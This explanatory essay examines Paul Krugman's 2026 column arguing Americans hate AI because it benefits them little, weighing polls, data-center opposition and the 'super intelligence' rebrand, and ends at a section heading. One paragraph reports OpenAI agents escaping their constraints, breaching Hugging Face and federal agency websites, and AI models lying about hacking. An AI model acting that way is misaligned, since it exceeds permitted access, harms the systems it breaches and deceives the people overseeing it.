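# Paul Krugman's argument that Americans hate AI because it does nothing for them

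## The column and its argument

Paul Krugman's *One More Reason Americans Hate AI* is a short column about why so many people in the United States dislike artificial intelligence. The second half of its title is "It Does Nothing for Them", and in the subtitle he sums up the economic case as trillions of dollars spent, higher interest rates and hardly any jobs. Krugman is an American economist who won the Nobel Memorial Prize in 2008 for his work on international trade. He wrote a column for The New York Times for about 25 years, until the end of 2024, and now writes on the newsletter platform Substack, where he posted this piece on September 30, 2026.

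A data center is a building full of computer servers, and companies use the largest new ones to train AI models and run them for users. Hyperscalers are the few companies, such as Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle, that build and rent out computing on a vast scale. Capital expenditure is the money they spend on lasting assets like buildings, chips and power equipment, as distinct from running costs like wages and electricity. NIMBYism, from "not in my back yard", means opposing a project because it would be near one's home. Someone who objects for that reason may not mind the same project elsewhere, but Krugman thinks such local objections grew into doubts about AI itself.

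### The renaming of AI

The column came out five weeks before the midterm elections of November 3, in which voters chose the whole House of Representatives and about a third of the Senate. The day before, President Donald Trump had hosted AI industry leaders for lunch at the White House. The New Indian Express' *Trump touts AI self-regulation at tech leaders meet* (2026), a report from the AFP news agency, lists Elon Musk, Jeff Bezos, Mark Zuckerberg and the heads of Microsoft, Google and Nvidia among the 31 guests. Trump argued for letting the industry regulate itself, while members of Congress were hearing from voters who wanted them to curb or slow AI because they feared its effects on jobs and society.

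OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, had made the timing worse. In July, its autonomous systems escaped their constraints and breached Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. The weekend before the lunch, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had also accessed the websites of three federal agencies, and on the Monday it canceled the release of its latest model. Krugman is probably referring to these incidents when he writes about AI models that hack into secure systems unprompted and then lie about it.

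In an executive order signed on the day of the lunch, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), Trump told federal agencies to write "super intelligence", or SI, instead of "artificial intelligence". He had tried out the name a week earlier at the United Nations, arguing that "artificial" made the technology sound fake. He then asked his followers on Truth Social, his social network, to choose between "super intelligence" and "superior intelligence". *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that "super intelligence" won 65 percent of more than 50,000 votes.

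The new name goes on letters, press statements, websites, reports and policy documents, but existing rules, contracts and grants keep the old one. The order defines SI as whatever federal law already defines as AI, roughly any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions in pursuit of goals that people have set. That would seem to include an ordinary spam filter. In the industry, "superintelligence" usually refers to a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities. Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, got 60 days to draft a new definition for Congress.

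The official reason for the change was that the old term understates what the technology can do. Lawler (2026), in *Trump, CEOs try to shed AI's toxic branding*, describes a more defensive motive. Leaders in Washington and Silicon Valley feared that public hostility to AI and data centers would hold the technology back, and they hoped a new label would help change public perception. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, had already begun to call data centers "superintelligence factories".

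Krugman reads the order the same way. In his account, Trump sees the public's antipathy as a marketing problem that he can solve by making everyone use a different word. Krugman thinks people have grounds for their dislike, in which case a new word won't do much. Early evidence, though thin, suggests that people prefer the old term. In a YouGov poll that week, which Lawler cites, 53 percent of respondents thought "artificial intelligence" the better term and 9 percent preferred "super intelligence". To find out whether the new label would make people feel any warmer about the technology, a pollster would have to put the same questions to two random halves of a sample, asking one half about AI and the other about SI.

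The name has been adopted unevenly since. Federal officials were mostly complying by early December, according to *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026). However, the State Department's page on an AI supply-chain agreement called it an effort on "Super Intelligence" and then used "AI" four times further down. Governor Gavin Newsom of California ordered his state's agencies to keep using "artificial intelligence". Trump called people who still use the old term "the enemy".

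### The steps of the argument

Krugman opens by stating that Americans "really, really hate AI". He cites a Wall Street Journal poll from September 2026 in which only 28 percent of respondents wanted the technology to move full speed ahead; everyone else, he writes, wanted it slowed or stopped. But a person can want a technology to slow down without hating it. People who use AI every day but worry about where it's heading would be in the same group as people who want nothing to do with it.

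Krugman then writes that the hostility began as NIMBYism about data centers and broadened into severe doubts about the whole technology. He covers this history in one sentence, without dates or polls from different years. Others were giving similar accounts at the time. Six weeks earlier, Axios' *Data center uproar scrambles the midterm election* (2026) described "scattered, localized NIMBYism" turning into a national movement that crossed party lines.

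Axios described opposition to data centers spreading from place to place, while Krugman describes opposition spreading from the buildings to the technology inside them. Protests in more counties would support Axios's account but wouldn't show whether Krugman's is right. Unease about AI could instead have come first, and people who already felt it may fight a data center because a county zoning board is the only body involved in the AI industry that has to listen to them. Telling which came first would require polls on AI in general from before the data center disputes took off.

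Krugman then says he finds all this odd. He remembers the "giddy optimism" of the 1990s technology boom, and he holds that Americans have historically been enthusiastic about technology, not Luddites (the English textile workers who smashed machines in the 1810s). In this column he bases the contrast on memory, though he had given figures on the public mood in earlier posts. One of the column's charts goes back to the 1990s, but it compares how much businesses invested in information technology in the two booms, not public attitudes.

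Krugman's first explanation for the hostility is fear. Prominent people warn almost daily that AI will wipe out humanity, or at least everyone's job, and he stresses that these warnings come from the industry itself and can't be dismissed as the work of left-wing cranks. He thinks the fear is justified, and cites the hacking. He also thinks part of the alarm is salesmanship, since a company that says its product could destroy the world is also telling investors how powerful the product is. These views are compatible, because a danger can be both real and exaggerated. He gives no evidence that the warnings changed public opinion, though it is plausible that they did.

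Krugman then gives the reason behind the column's title. Alongside the fear, he sees a "more prosaic" reason, which is that AI is a technology "of, by and for oligarchs" and hardly any of the gains reach regular Americans. He uses "oligarch" to mean someone whose wealth brings political power. He does not support the claim here with figures on who has gained from AI and how much, such as data on wages, share ownership, or what people get out of free chatbots, but turns to jobs instead.

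The claim about jobs is a big one. Never in history, he writes, have corporations spent so much to create so few of them, and the spending has also played a major part in pushing up interest rates. For interest rates he refers readers to a primer he had published the Sunday before. For jobs he sets out a chain of evidence:

- Employment in the official category that includes data centers, along with several other activities, has fallen since November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT.
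- The investment is enormous. He cites projections by the economist Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh of the biggest capital-expenditure boom in American history, ahead of the railroads after the Civil War, and adds that investment in information technology is already a larger share of the economy than it was in the 1990s.
- Nonresidential construction, which is building for businesses and governments rather than housing, has been roughly flat since Trump returned to office. A construction boom on the scale of the spending ought to be visible there.
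- The reason it isn't visible, on Van Nieuwerburgh's figures, is that only about a third of the cost of a large AI campus goes on the facility and its power supply. The rest buys computer hardware and related systems, and Krugman says that most of the hardware comes from abroad.

This is by far the best-documented part of the column. Krugman also concedes here that some construction jobs will appear, and he recommends a post by the economist Jared Bernstein on how to make them good jobs.

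Last, Krugman considers whether any of this will matter politically, and he sees signs that it will. He writes that so much was going wrong for Republicans that it was hard to single out one issue, but he points to a New York Times article by Chris Caldwell on the deep unpopularity of data centers. The article is another commentator's judgment, written five weeks before the vote.

### The logic

According to the column's title, AI does "nothing" for Americans, but according to its text, "hardly any of the benefits" get through to them. The difference is more than a headline's usual exaggeration, because the first phrase describes an amount and the second a share. A technology could do each household a fair amount of good and still send nearly all of its gains to a few owners, which would make the title false and the text true. Conversely, if AI had produced very little for anybody so far,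 ordinary people might have received a decent share of the benefits and still gained almost nothing.

The explanation depends on whether people resent getting nothing from AI or resent the share going to billionaires. Finding a use for the technology might win over people with the first complaint, but those with the second could use a chatbot every day, find it helpful, and resent the billionaires just as much.

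Krugman's title presents the lack of benefit as one "more" reason for the hostility, and he brings it in after fear, with an "also". He doesn't say that it's the main reason or how much of the hostility it accounts for, which makes his position modest and rather hard to refute. A survey in which most people named job losses or loss of human control as their chief worry wouldn't contradict him, since he already lists fear as a reason, but it wouldn't support him either. He is committed to something like the claim that fewer ordinary Americans would dislike AI if more of its gains reached them. Researchers could test this by checking, for example, whether people who gain from AI think better of it than similar people who don't, or whether opinions shift when people learn who gains.

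Krugman's charts cover employment, investment and construction. At most they show that the boom creates few jobs, not that this is why Americans hate AI. For that to be true, people would have to know or sense that the jobs aren't coming, and dislike AI partly because of it. Krugman gives no evidence for either. Very few people follow employment by industry category, and someone might detest AI while believing everything a developer has said about jobs at the local data center. Plenty of popular products also come from plants with hardly any workers, so a low headcount isn't enough to make people hate something.

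A more charitable reading is probably closer to what Krugman means. Near the end of the passage on jobs, he calls job creation the usual argument for policies that favor oligarchs and says it is unconvincing here. On this reading, people resent AI because a few of its backers are getting very rich on a technology that those same backers describe as dangerous. Jobs would normally soften that resentment, but AI creates too few of them. This account is coherent, but it attributes the dislike to fear and to anger about inequality, and uses the shortage of jobs only to explain why nothing offsets it. The charts document that shortage but provide no evidence of the fear or anger.

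The argument is strongest in the places where data centers are built. Towns that put up with the noise, land use and demand for electricity want something in return, and they have traditionally been offered jobs. If few jobs come, residents can see that for themselves. So if Krugman is right that the hostility started with local disputes, his job figures help explain fairly directly how it started, but they explain much less about why people who live far from any data center have come to distrust AI.

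The column discusses jobs in two senses. Krugman says that building and running AI creates few jobs, and when he discusses fear, he brings up the jobs that AI may eliminate when employers use it. We can learn little about one from evidence on the other. Even if data centers needed ten times as many electricians, an office worker would have just as much reason to fear being replaced by software.

### How his explanation changed

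Krugman had been writing about related questions for a year. *Why Aren't We Partying Like It's 1999?*, published on October 7, 2025, asked why a technology boom as large as that of the 1990s had brought none of that decade's cheerfulness. He was asking about gloom over the economy and the country, and AI was only part of his answer. The piece includes figures that the later column lacks. About 60 percent of Americans were satisfied with the way things were going in 1999, and about half as many in 2025. In April 1999, 47.4 percent of respondents to a Conference Board survey called jobs plentiful and 12.5 percent called them hard to get; by August 2025 the figures were 26.9 and 19.1 percent.

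He gave three reasons for the difference. The economy was weaker than the standard measures suggested, with few layoffs but very little hiring. People feared AI in a way that, as best he could remember, they had not feared the internet. And the political situation was souring how people saw the economy, which he admitted was hard to prove. He took seriously the prospect that AI would eliminate whole categories of jobs, but as a "card-carrying economist" he doubted it would cause mass unemployment, because people had been predicting that from automation since the 1930s and it had not happened. His three reasons did not include oligarchs or neighbors objecting to a building site.

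By June 2026 the question had become hatred of AI itself. Krugman, in *Why Does Everyone Hate AI?*, started from an incident in which students booed Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, for praising AI in a commencement speech. He listed five explanations and said that they didn't exclude one another:

1. The companies frightened people. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, had said that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment as high as 20 percent within one to five years. Krugman thought such talk was meant to impress investors and to scare businesses into buying.
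2. People feel that AI is forced on them, at work by employers and at home by products such as Google's search engine.
3. Data centers are a visible reminder of the costs. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll 57 percent of Americans said they would oppose one in their neighborhood, and 14 percent would support it.
4. Technology companies had already lost the public's trust. In 2015, 71 percent of respondents to a survey by the Pew Research Center thought these companies had a positive effect on the country; by 2022 the goodwill was gone. Krugman blamed social media and "enshittification", a slang word for the way online products get worse as their owners squeeze more money out of them.
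5. People associate AI with the oligarchs who promote it, and expect it to concentrate wealth still further.

He lists data centers third among several causes here and doesn't say the hostility began with them. That claim first appears in September. His point about trust even suggests an earlier start, because if Americans had soured on the technology companies by the year ChatGPT was released, some of the ill will existed before AI arrived.

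The September column grew out of the fifth item, a subject in which Krugman had a standing interest. In a primer on concentrated wealth, he promised readers his thoughts on how an existing oligarchy would steer AI in destructive directions. But in June he emphasized power and inequality. The complaint was that AI would make the richest people even richer, and he supported it with a poll in which large majorities wanted the government to reduce inequality, a finding that applies to AI only by extension. He was not yet arguing that ordinary people get next to nothing out of the technology. He acknowledged that many people use chatbots voluntarily, for convenience or to get more done at work, which presumably means they get some benefit.

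Krugman leaves two of his June explanations, forced use and lost trust, out of his September 30 argument. This isn't a contradiction, since he had already covered them, but it means the lack of benefit has to explain more of the hostility to AI. Both omitted explanations can also apply to people who benefit from AI. An accountant whose software saves an hour a day can still resent having had no say in using it and distrust the company that sold it.

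On September 15, two weeks before the column, Krugman (2026) discussed the politics of AI in *Why Is Trump Still Boosting AI?* He couldn't think of another technology that had inspired so much hate across such a wide political spectrum, and he cited a University of Massachusetts Amherst poll in which a quarter of Republicans disapproved of Trump's position on AI. He thought Trump still supported it partly because members of the Trump family have financial stakes in the industry, and partly because of overconfidence. He also argued that Trump needed the AI boom because job growth was weak, tariffs had raised prices, and the war with Iran had driven up the cost of fuel. AI investment and the stock prices that rose with it were the one thing that seemed to be going right. Krugman saw little evidence so far of either the mass job losses or the soaring productivity that industry leaders had talked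 about, but he cautioned that it was still early.

Fear of AI is a theme in all of these posts. Krugman doesn't make the argument about interest rates and missing jobs until the end of September 2026, and it is hard to reconcile with what he wrote at the start. In October 2025 he credited the data center boom with probably keeping the United States out of a recession, because the spending offset the damage from tariffs. If he was right, the boom protected many jobs in shops, factories and offices with no connection to AI, and the people in them benefited whether or not they noticed. A chart of employment in the category that includes data centers doesn't count those people.

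## What polls show, and when the hostility began

Krugman assumes that Americans hate AI and that the hatred began with data centers. If people are merely nervous about AI, there is less hostility for the lack of benefits to explain. And if they were nervous before they had heard of data centers, the small number of people who work in those buildings can't explain how the feeling started.

### Slowing AI down

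For the first claim, Krugman relies on the Wall Street Journal poll in which 28 percent of respondents wanted AI to move full speed ahead. He doesn't give the question's wording or the sample size. He counts "everyone else" as wanting AI slowed or stopped and doesn't mention anyone who was unsure, though many polls on AI find a fair number of people who are. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that when the nonpartisan Pew Research Center asked 5,119 adults in February 2026 about the speed of AI's advance, 16 percent weren't sure what they thought. If the same share of the Journal's respondents had no opinion, 56 percent wanted AI slowed or stopped, rather than the 72 percent Krugman's count implies.

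That would still be a majority, and other pollsters have found majorities too. In Pew's survey, 63 percent thought AI was advancing too quickly, 19 percent thought the pace was about right and 2 percent thought it was too slow. The Associated Press and NORC, a research organization at the University of Chicago, asked 2,140 adults a similar question from September 24 to 28, finishing two days before the column came out. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that 64 percent answered too fast, 27 percent about right and 8 percent too slow, with a sampling error of plus or minus 2.9 points. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 76 percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans chose "too fast".

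These figures don't show a rise in the share of people who think AI is moving too fast. That share was about the same in AP-NORC's September poll as in Pew's February poll. Almost everyone in the AP-NORC poll gave an opinion, but some of Pew's respondents were unsure, and 75 percent of the rest said AI was moving too fast. Leaving out the unsure respondents therefore makes the September share look lower than February's, but I wouldn't call that a decline because the two organizations use different panels and wording.

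Fox News (2025) found the same preference for caution the year before. In its mid-December poll of 1,001 registered voters, about 8 in 10 favored a careful approach to developing AI and 2 in 10 preferred rapid advancement. Fox News described the careful approach as a way to manage risks to the country and the rapid one as a way to stay ahead of countries like China. Even with that appeal to national rivalry, rapid development had no more support than it did in the Journal's poll nine months later.

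Someone who doesn't hate AI may still want it to slow down because they doubt that companies and governments are managing the risks well. Ortutay and Sanders note that leaders of the companies building the most advanced models have called for a slowdown so that regulation can catch up, and Krugman's way of counting would include those leaders among the people who hate AI.

Some of the people the AP interviewed are similarly hard to sort. Stephanie Stewart, a science teacher in Utah, regularly uses AI to write assignments, but she is frustrated that Trump won't regulate it and worries about its effect on children. Kelly Opp, a 62-year-old Republican in Albuquerque, finds AI wonderful for some purposes but fears it will make people lazy. The speed of its development doesn't bother her. Both women see good and bad in AI, but Stewart might well want it slowed and Opp might not.

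Wanting AI development to end would be a better sign of hatred. The main finding of CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (September 18, 2026) was that Americans wanted to slow AI's development, not stop it. Most worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. They were also concerned about jobs but optimistic about scientific advances, and pessimism outweighed optimism overall. This suggests that, among the people Krugman counts together, far more want to slow AI than to stop it.

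### Opinions of AI itself

Other pollsters have asked people directly whether AI is good or bad, most recently in a large poll that came three weeks after the column. According to ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026), 57 percent of respondents called AI bad for society and 42 percent called it good. They split almost evenly on its effect on their own lives, with 50 percent saying AI was good for them and 49 percent saying it was bad.

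Half of Americans think AI does them some good, which counts against the claim in the column's title that it does nothing for them. Respondents weren't asked how much good it does, so the benefit may be small. The gap between the two answers also means that some people think AI is good for them but bad for people as a whole. They can't be objecting that they personally get nothing from it, although they could still object that the wrong people get most of the benefit.

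How negative the public looks depends a good deal on the answers a pollster offers. ABC and its partners, the Washington Post and the polling firm Ipsos, evidently pushed people to choose a side, because the two answers add up to 99 percent. In February, Gottfried and colleagues had let people say that AI's effect on society over the next 20 years would be equally positive and negative. Thirty-one percent said so and another 13 percent weren't sure, so many Americans seem to be ambivalent about AI when they don't have to pick a side. Forty percent expected a negative effect, well short of a majority, and 16 percent expected a positive one.

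People who "really, really" hate AI would probably give the most negative answer a poll offers. In the ABC poll, 17 percent called AI "extremely" bad for society. Navigator Research, a Democratic-aligned firm that tests political messages, asks instead whether people view AI favorably. Boudreau (2026) reports in *Chatbot Curious, Data Center Skeptical* that in September 51 percent of respondents had an unfavorable view and 29 percent had a "very" unfavorable one.

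On these two measures, between a sixth and three-tenths of Americans feel roughly the way Krugman describes. They far outnumber the enthusiasts, since only 2 percent called AI extremely good for society and 13 percent viewed it very favorably. But 42 percent of Navigator's respondents had a favorable opinion of AI, 55 percent used AI tools at least once a week, and just 16 percent named AI as a priority for the president and Congress, compared with 60 percent for inflation and the cost of living.

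Krugman calls the hatred of AI "one unifying dynamic in America today". He has a point about the speed of AI, which majorities of both parties think is too fast, but the parties disagree about whether AI is a good thing. In the ABC poll, 63 percent of Democrats called AI bad for society, while Republicans were slightly more likely to call it good (51 percent) than bad (47 percent). Navigator found a similar split by 2024 vote. Half of Trump voters viewed AI favorably, while 59 percent of Kamala Harris voters viewed it unfavorably.

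Americans are less divided over data centers than over AI. In Boudreau's figures, 58 percent viewed data centers unfavorably, including a majority of Republicans, and 38 percent viewed them very unfavorably. The polls are much stronger evidence that Americans hate data centers than that they hate AI, as Krugman claims.

### Ratings of Trump

Two of the polls Krugman cites are about the president's handling of AI. He cites the Journal's finding that only 7 percent of Americans trust Trump's leadership in regulating the technology. In the AP-NORC poll that same month, 31 percent approved of how Trump was dealing with AI and 67 percent disapproved.

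Support for Trump was four times as high in one poll as in the other, probably because the Journal asked people to choose among several possible regulators, so anyone who preferred Congress or an expert agency counted against him. When Fox asked a question of that type in December, only 11 percent of voters wanted the president to regulate AI, but the technology industry, the state governments and Congress got no more than 28 percent each. A low score on such a list is weak evidence of how many people object to Trump in particular.

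In Puck's *July 2026 Voter Omnibus Topline* (2026), 30 percent of respondents approved of Trump's handling of AI, 47 percent disapproved and 22 percent were unsure. Approval was almost the same as in the AP-NORC poll two months later, but disapproval was 20 points lower. Some of the difference may be real, because AI had a bad stretch in the news from July to September, and Puck polled voters while AP-NORC polled all adults. But a good part of it probably comes, again, from letting people say they didn't know.

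Disapproval of Trump on AI may also have more to do with Trump than with AI. In the same poll, Puck asked about his handling of the celebrations for the country's 250th anniversary. Fifty percent disapproved, slightly more than on AI, though few of them can have objected to the anniversary itself.

The University of Massachusetts Amherst poll that Krugman used on September 15 has the same weakness as evidence. It found that a quarter of Republicans disapproved of Trump's position on AI, but it is a poorer measure of their views on AI itself than the AP-NORC poll, in which more than half of Republicans said the technology was developing too fast. Many Republicans must have held that view without disapproving of Trump's position.

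Krugman suggests that Trump's backing "probably taints the technology even further". If so, some of the hostility among Democrats is partisan and would fade under a Democratic president. The gap between the parties in the ABC poll fits that idea, but testing it would require polls from before and after Trump embraced AI, broken down by party.

### The jump in 2023

Krugman's second claim is about the order of events, and one set of polls is especially useful for checking it. Since 2021, Pew has asked Americans whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them feel more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or both equally. The results are in Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026), a topline, which lists a poll's exact questions and the percentage of respondents who chose each answer.

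| Date of survey | More concerned than excited | Equally concerned and excited | More excited than concerned |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% |
| December 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% |
| July–August 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% |
| August 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% |
| June 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% |
| June 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% |

Nearly all the change happened in under eight months, between December 2022 and early August 2023. People with mixed feelings had been the largest group, but by August about half the public was mainly concerned. That figure has barely moved since, and the differences among the last four surveys are small enough to be sampling error. Pew's 2021 question described AI as computer programs that learn to do tasks people typically do. Pew then reworded the question, but this can't explain the later jump, because the results just before and after the rewording were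 almost identical.

OpenAI had released ChatGPT only about two weeks before the December 2022 survey, and most people had not yet tried it. It became famous over the following months. In May 2023, hundreds of AI scientists and executives, including the heads of the leading companies, signed a statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI to the risks of pandemics and nuclear war. The timing fits Krugman's other explanation, that the industry frightened people, although Pew's question doesn't show what people were reacting to. People already gave job loss as one of their main reasons for concern in 2021, according to Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026).

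The timing fits the complaint about missing benefits less well. In 2023 only 18 percent of adults had ever used ChatGPT, according to Gottfried and colleagues, so few people could have been disappointed by it. By early 2026 the share was 44 percent, yet overall concern was the same as three years earlier. If people dislike AI because it does nothing for them, one might expect concern to ease as more of them found a use for it. This is a weak test, though, because using a chatbot isn't the same as gaining much from it, and some new users may have grown less worried while other people grew more so.

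Polls show that the public turned against data centers much later. Change Research's *Opposition to Data Centers Has Grown Sharply Since 2025* reports that in March 2025 voters were about evenly split on having a data center built nearby, with 37 percent for and 40 percent against. Opposition had reached 64 percent by December and was above 70 percent by April 2026. According to Futurism, Heatmap, a climate and energy news outlet, found the same rise somewhat later, with opposition to a nearby data center growing from 42 percent in September 2025 to at least 70 percent by June 2026.

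A majority of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in the summer of 2023, but a majority opposed having a data center nearby only toward the end of 2025, or later in some polls. Local fights over data centers, which may well have begun earlier, are unlikely to have soured the whole country on AI in early 2023, because many people still knew little about the buildings three years later. Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 8,512 adults that January, and Gramlich, Kennedy and colleagues report that a quarter had heard nothing at all about data centers and half had heard only a little. E&E News' *Most Americans know little about data centers, poll finds* describes an earlier Navigator poll in which only about a quarter of the public had heard even a little about a data center coming to their community.

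General worry about AI therefore came first, by about two years. Krugman's sentence has the order wrong if it is read as a history of how Americans became uneasy about the technology.

### Whether data centers made it worse

Krugman could answer that being "more concerned than excited" about AI, or wanting it to slow down, isn't the same as hating it. Perhaps people were uneasy from 2023 on, and data centers later turned their unease into anger. We can check this by looking at opinions about AI during the months when opposition to data centers was rising fastest.

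Between June 2025 and June 2026, the share of people who told Pew they were more concerned than excited about AI rose only from 50 to 52 percent, while opposition to nearby data centers went from a minority view to that of a large majority. However, Pew's question doesn't measure how strongly people feel, so someone who was slightly more concerned than excited in 2025 and furious a year later would have given the same answer both times.

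The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania ran a more direct test in two surveys of about 1,300 adults each, conducted in February and March 2026 and in June and July, and reported in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The researchers asked about data centers and about AI's likely effects in 13 areas, from medical research to children's safety online. In Annenberg's *Opposition to local data centers rises sharply*, the analyst Shawn Patterson Jr. calls people's expectations of AI "essentially unchanged" over a period when opposition to a local data center rose 12 points.

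If hostility were spreading from the buildings to the technology, some of it should have shown up in those 13 areas. The surveys were only about four months apart, so it may not have had time to appear. People also already had a low opinion of AI, and medical research was the only area where more of them expected it to help than to harm. Even so, the result goes against Krugman, and it comes from the closest thing to a controlled comparison published on the question, since the same researchers asked about both subjects at the same two times.

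Navigator's surveys are the best evidence for Krugman's view. Boudreau reports that in December 2025, 49 percent of Americans viewed AI favorably and 41 percent unfavorably. By September 2026, 42 percent viewed it favorably and 51 percent unfavorably. Over the same nine months, the share opposed to a data center in their community rose from 32 to 58 percent. More Americans still viewed AI favorably than unfavorably at the end of 2025, more than two years after Pew first found a majority concerned about it. This suggests that outright dislike is newer than worry.

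Opinions of AI and of data centers fell together in Navigator's polls, and a third factor could have caused both declines. Many events in 2026 could have done so, including the escape of OpenAI's systems in July and the warnings from company leaders in September. Both came after Pew's June survey, and the September warnings also came after Annenberg's second survey. If opinions of AI held steady until midsummer and then dropped, those events would be a likelier cause than data centers, which had been losing support since the previous year. Navigator's two polling dates are too far apart to show when the drop happened. Pew's next survey will show whether concern has moved from the level it reached in 2023.

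We can also ask whether the people who turned against AI are the ones most hostile to data centers. They don't seem to be. The national average in Pew's series hides two opposite movements:

- Among adults under 30, the share mainly concerned about AI went from 42 percent in 2023 to 39, 47 and then 55 percent in 2026.
- Among people aged 50 to 64, it fell from 59 percent to 56, 52 and then 47.

Figures for age groups have larger sampling errors than national ones, but a steady fall over three surveys in a row is unlikely to be chance. Boudreau lists people aged 55 and over among the groups most opposed to a local data center, at 63 percent. So opposition to local data centers was especially strong in roughly the age range where concern about AI was easing. Young adults did become more pessimistic about jobs. The share of adults under 30 who think AI will mean fewer jobs rose from 61 percent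 in 2024 to 73 percent in 2026, according to Pew Research Center.

Regional differences in opinion give Krugman's argument a little more support. Many of the new data centers are going to rural areas, and rural Americans viewed AI unfavorably by 55 percent to 37 percent in Navigator's September poll, while city dwellers were almost evenly divided. But rural and urban people differ in age, income, politics and how much they use AI, and Navigator's figures don't adjust for those differences. Navigator also lists the South, where many data centers are being built, among the regions with the worst opinion of AI, but the South's figures were identical to the national ones.

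Some evidence suggests that hostility to AI drives opposition to data centers, rather than the reverse. A June 2026 poll of Americans by the consulting firm Milltown Partners found that only a small fraction of people who opposed data centers lived near one. Axios' *Data centers become the face of AI backlash* (2026) presents the opposition as an expression of anger at an AI future that many people don't want but fear they will have to pay for. Milltown advises leading AI labs, so some of its clients have a stake in how people read its findings. Opponents who live far from a data center may also be worried about electricity bills and water rather than AI. Still, the finding makes NIMBYism a poor description of most of the opposition.

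Pew may already have the data to show whether the people who thought worst of data centers in January 2026 became more worried about AI afterward or had been more worried all along. It draws its respondents from a standing panel, so some of the people who answered its data center questions that month probably also answered its question about concern over AI in both June 2025 and June 2026.

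## Local opposition to data centers, and the 2026 elections

Americans were uneasy about AI before most of them had heard of data centers, but the buildings gave them something to fight.

### Vineland and Wilmington

In 2021 Andrew and Stevi Groetsch began building a house across from farmland in Vineland, New Jersey. One night in September 2025, their daughter's bedroom windows began to vibrate with a loud mechanical hum. *The Big Greedy Data Center Next Door* (Aronoff, 2026) traces the noise to the state's largest data center, about a mile down the road. DataOne owns and runs the site for Nebius, a Dutch firm that rents out computing power. Nebius installs the chips and will supply computing capacity to Microsoft under a five-year deal worth up to $19.4 billion. Microsoft will reportedly use that capacity to build language models and an AI assistant for consumers. To meet the contract,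 the site needs at least 300 megawatts of power, nearly double the city's generating capacity.

Andrew's complaint is one any neighbor might make about a factory. The couple had just spent a lot on the house, they pay a lot of taxes, and now there was a noise they hadn't expected. Aronoff's complaint is broader and much closer to Krugman's. She suggests that data centers may perfectly represent an economy built to benefit people who are already rich. Either complaint can bring someone to the same public meeting, so it is hard to tell from the size of the crowd which one motivated people to come.

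Residents of Vineland organized against a data center after construction had started, so they had less leverage than people who hear of a project before their council votes on it. In November, Democrats unexpectedly won New Jersey's 2nd congressional district, which includes the city. Aronoff (2026), in *Did Data Centers Make the Difference for Democrats?*, takes the result as a sign that data centers played a role in the midterms.

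Opponents in Wilmington, Ohio, got involved earlier and won outright. In February 2026 the city council rezoned about 546 acres of rural land for data centers, and residents collected enough signatures to force a public vote on all four rezonings. Lundry (2026), in *Data Center Doldrums*, writes that the developer's deal reportedly fell through over the summer. The vote went ahead, and about 80 percent of voters chose to overturn the rezonings, presumably to keep out future developers as well.

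Local opposition does not always stop a data center. In Festus, Missouri, residents voted out every council member running for reelection who had supported a local data center, but the project went ahead.

### How far the opposition has spread

The most widely cited count of failed projects comes from Data Center Watch, a research group run by the AI security company 10a Labs. The group counted 75 canceled projects in the first three months of 2026, worth about $130 billion, or roughly $1.7 billion each on average, according to *Trump Lashes Out at Data Centre Opponents* (Childs, 2026).

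This is a useful measure of developers' setbacks, but it doesn't reliably show how many of them residents caused. Developers also drop projects because they can't get power or financing, and they may look at several sites when they intend to build on one. In Wilmington, for example, the deal collapsed after residents had forced a referendum but before anyone voted, so a researcher would have to decide whether to credit the residents. The dollar figures are less reliable than the number of projects because a developer can announce a large sum long before committing to spend it.

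Moratoriums, which pause approvals for a set time, are mostly local. Maine's legislature passed a statewide one, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it. Ohio has more than 200 operating data centers, and in an October poll by Bowling Green State University, 71 percent of residents favored a temporary ban on building more (Trapnell, 2026, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*). In Pennsylvania, Governor Josh Shapiro chose new restrictions over a ban. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that they cover energy costs and environmental protection, among other things, and give towns more say over what companies build.

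Opposition to data centers is unusually strong. *Big Tech Crashes Headlong Into American Democracy* (Cooper, 2026) describes the latest Heatmap poll, in which 75 percent of Americans opposed a data center, including 61 percent who were strongly opposed, and 15 percent supported one. *The Data Center Backlash Is a Rare Bright Spot in American Politics* (Ford, 2026) cites a Gallup poll in which 71 percent opposed a data center in their area. Opposition to a local nuclear power plant has never gone above 63 percent in Gallup's polling.

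Republicans have had to change their position quickly. In 2025 all but five House Republicans voted for a version of Trump's tax and spending bill that would have barred states and towns from regulating AI models or data centers for ten years. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban, as Cooper recounts. By August 2026 Tom Tiffany, the Republican candidate for governor of Wisconsin and a close Trump ally, was attacking his Democratic opponent in ads for having said that Wisconsin might one day host AI data centers serving the whole world.

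Some on the right had been hostile for longer. Semafor's *Trump is betting his presidency on AI. Can he sell it?* names Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, and the broadcaster Tucker Carlson alongside progressive politicians, and connects their shared cause to resentment of Big Tech. When Trump defended data centers on Truth Social, his followers berated him. The Nation (2026) quotes one who was already under water restrictions and another who expected Trump to profit from the data centers. Angry replies are a biased sample, but exit polls in November also found that most Republican voters didn't want a data center in their community.

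"Alliance" may be too strong a word, because people who agree on stopping a data center can disagree about nearly everything else, including whether the government should regulate AI.

### Whether "NIMBYism" is fair

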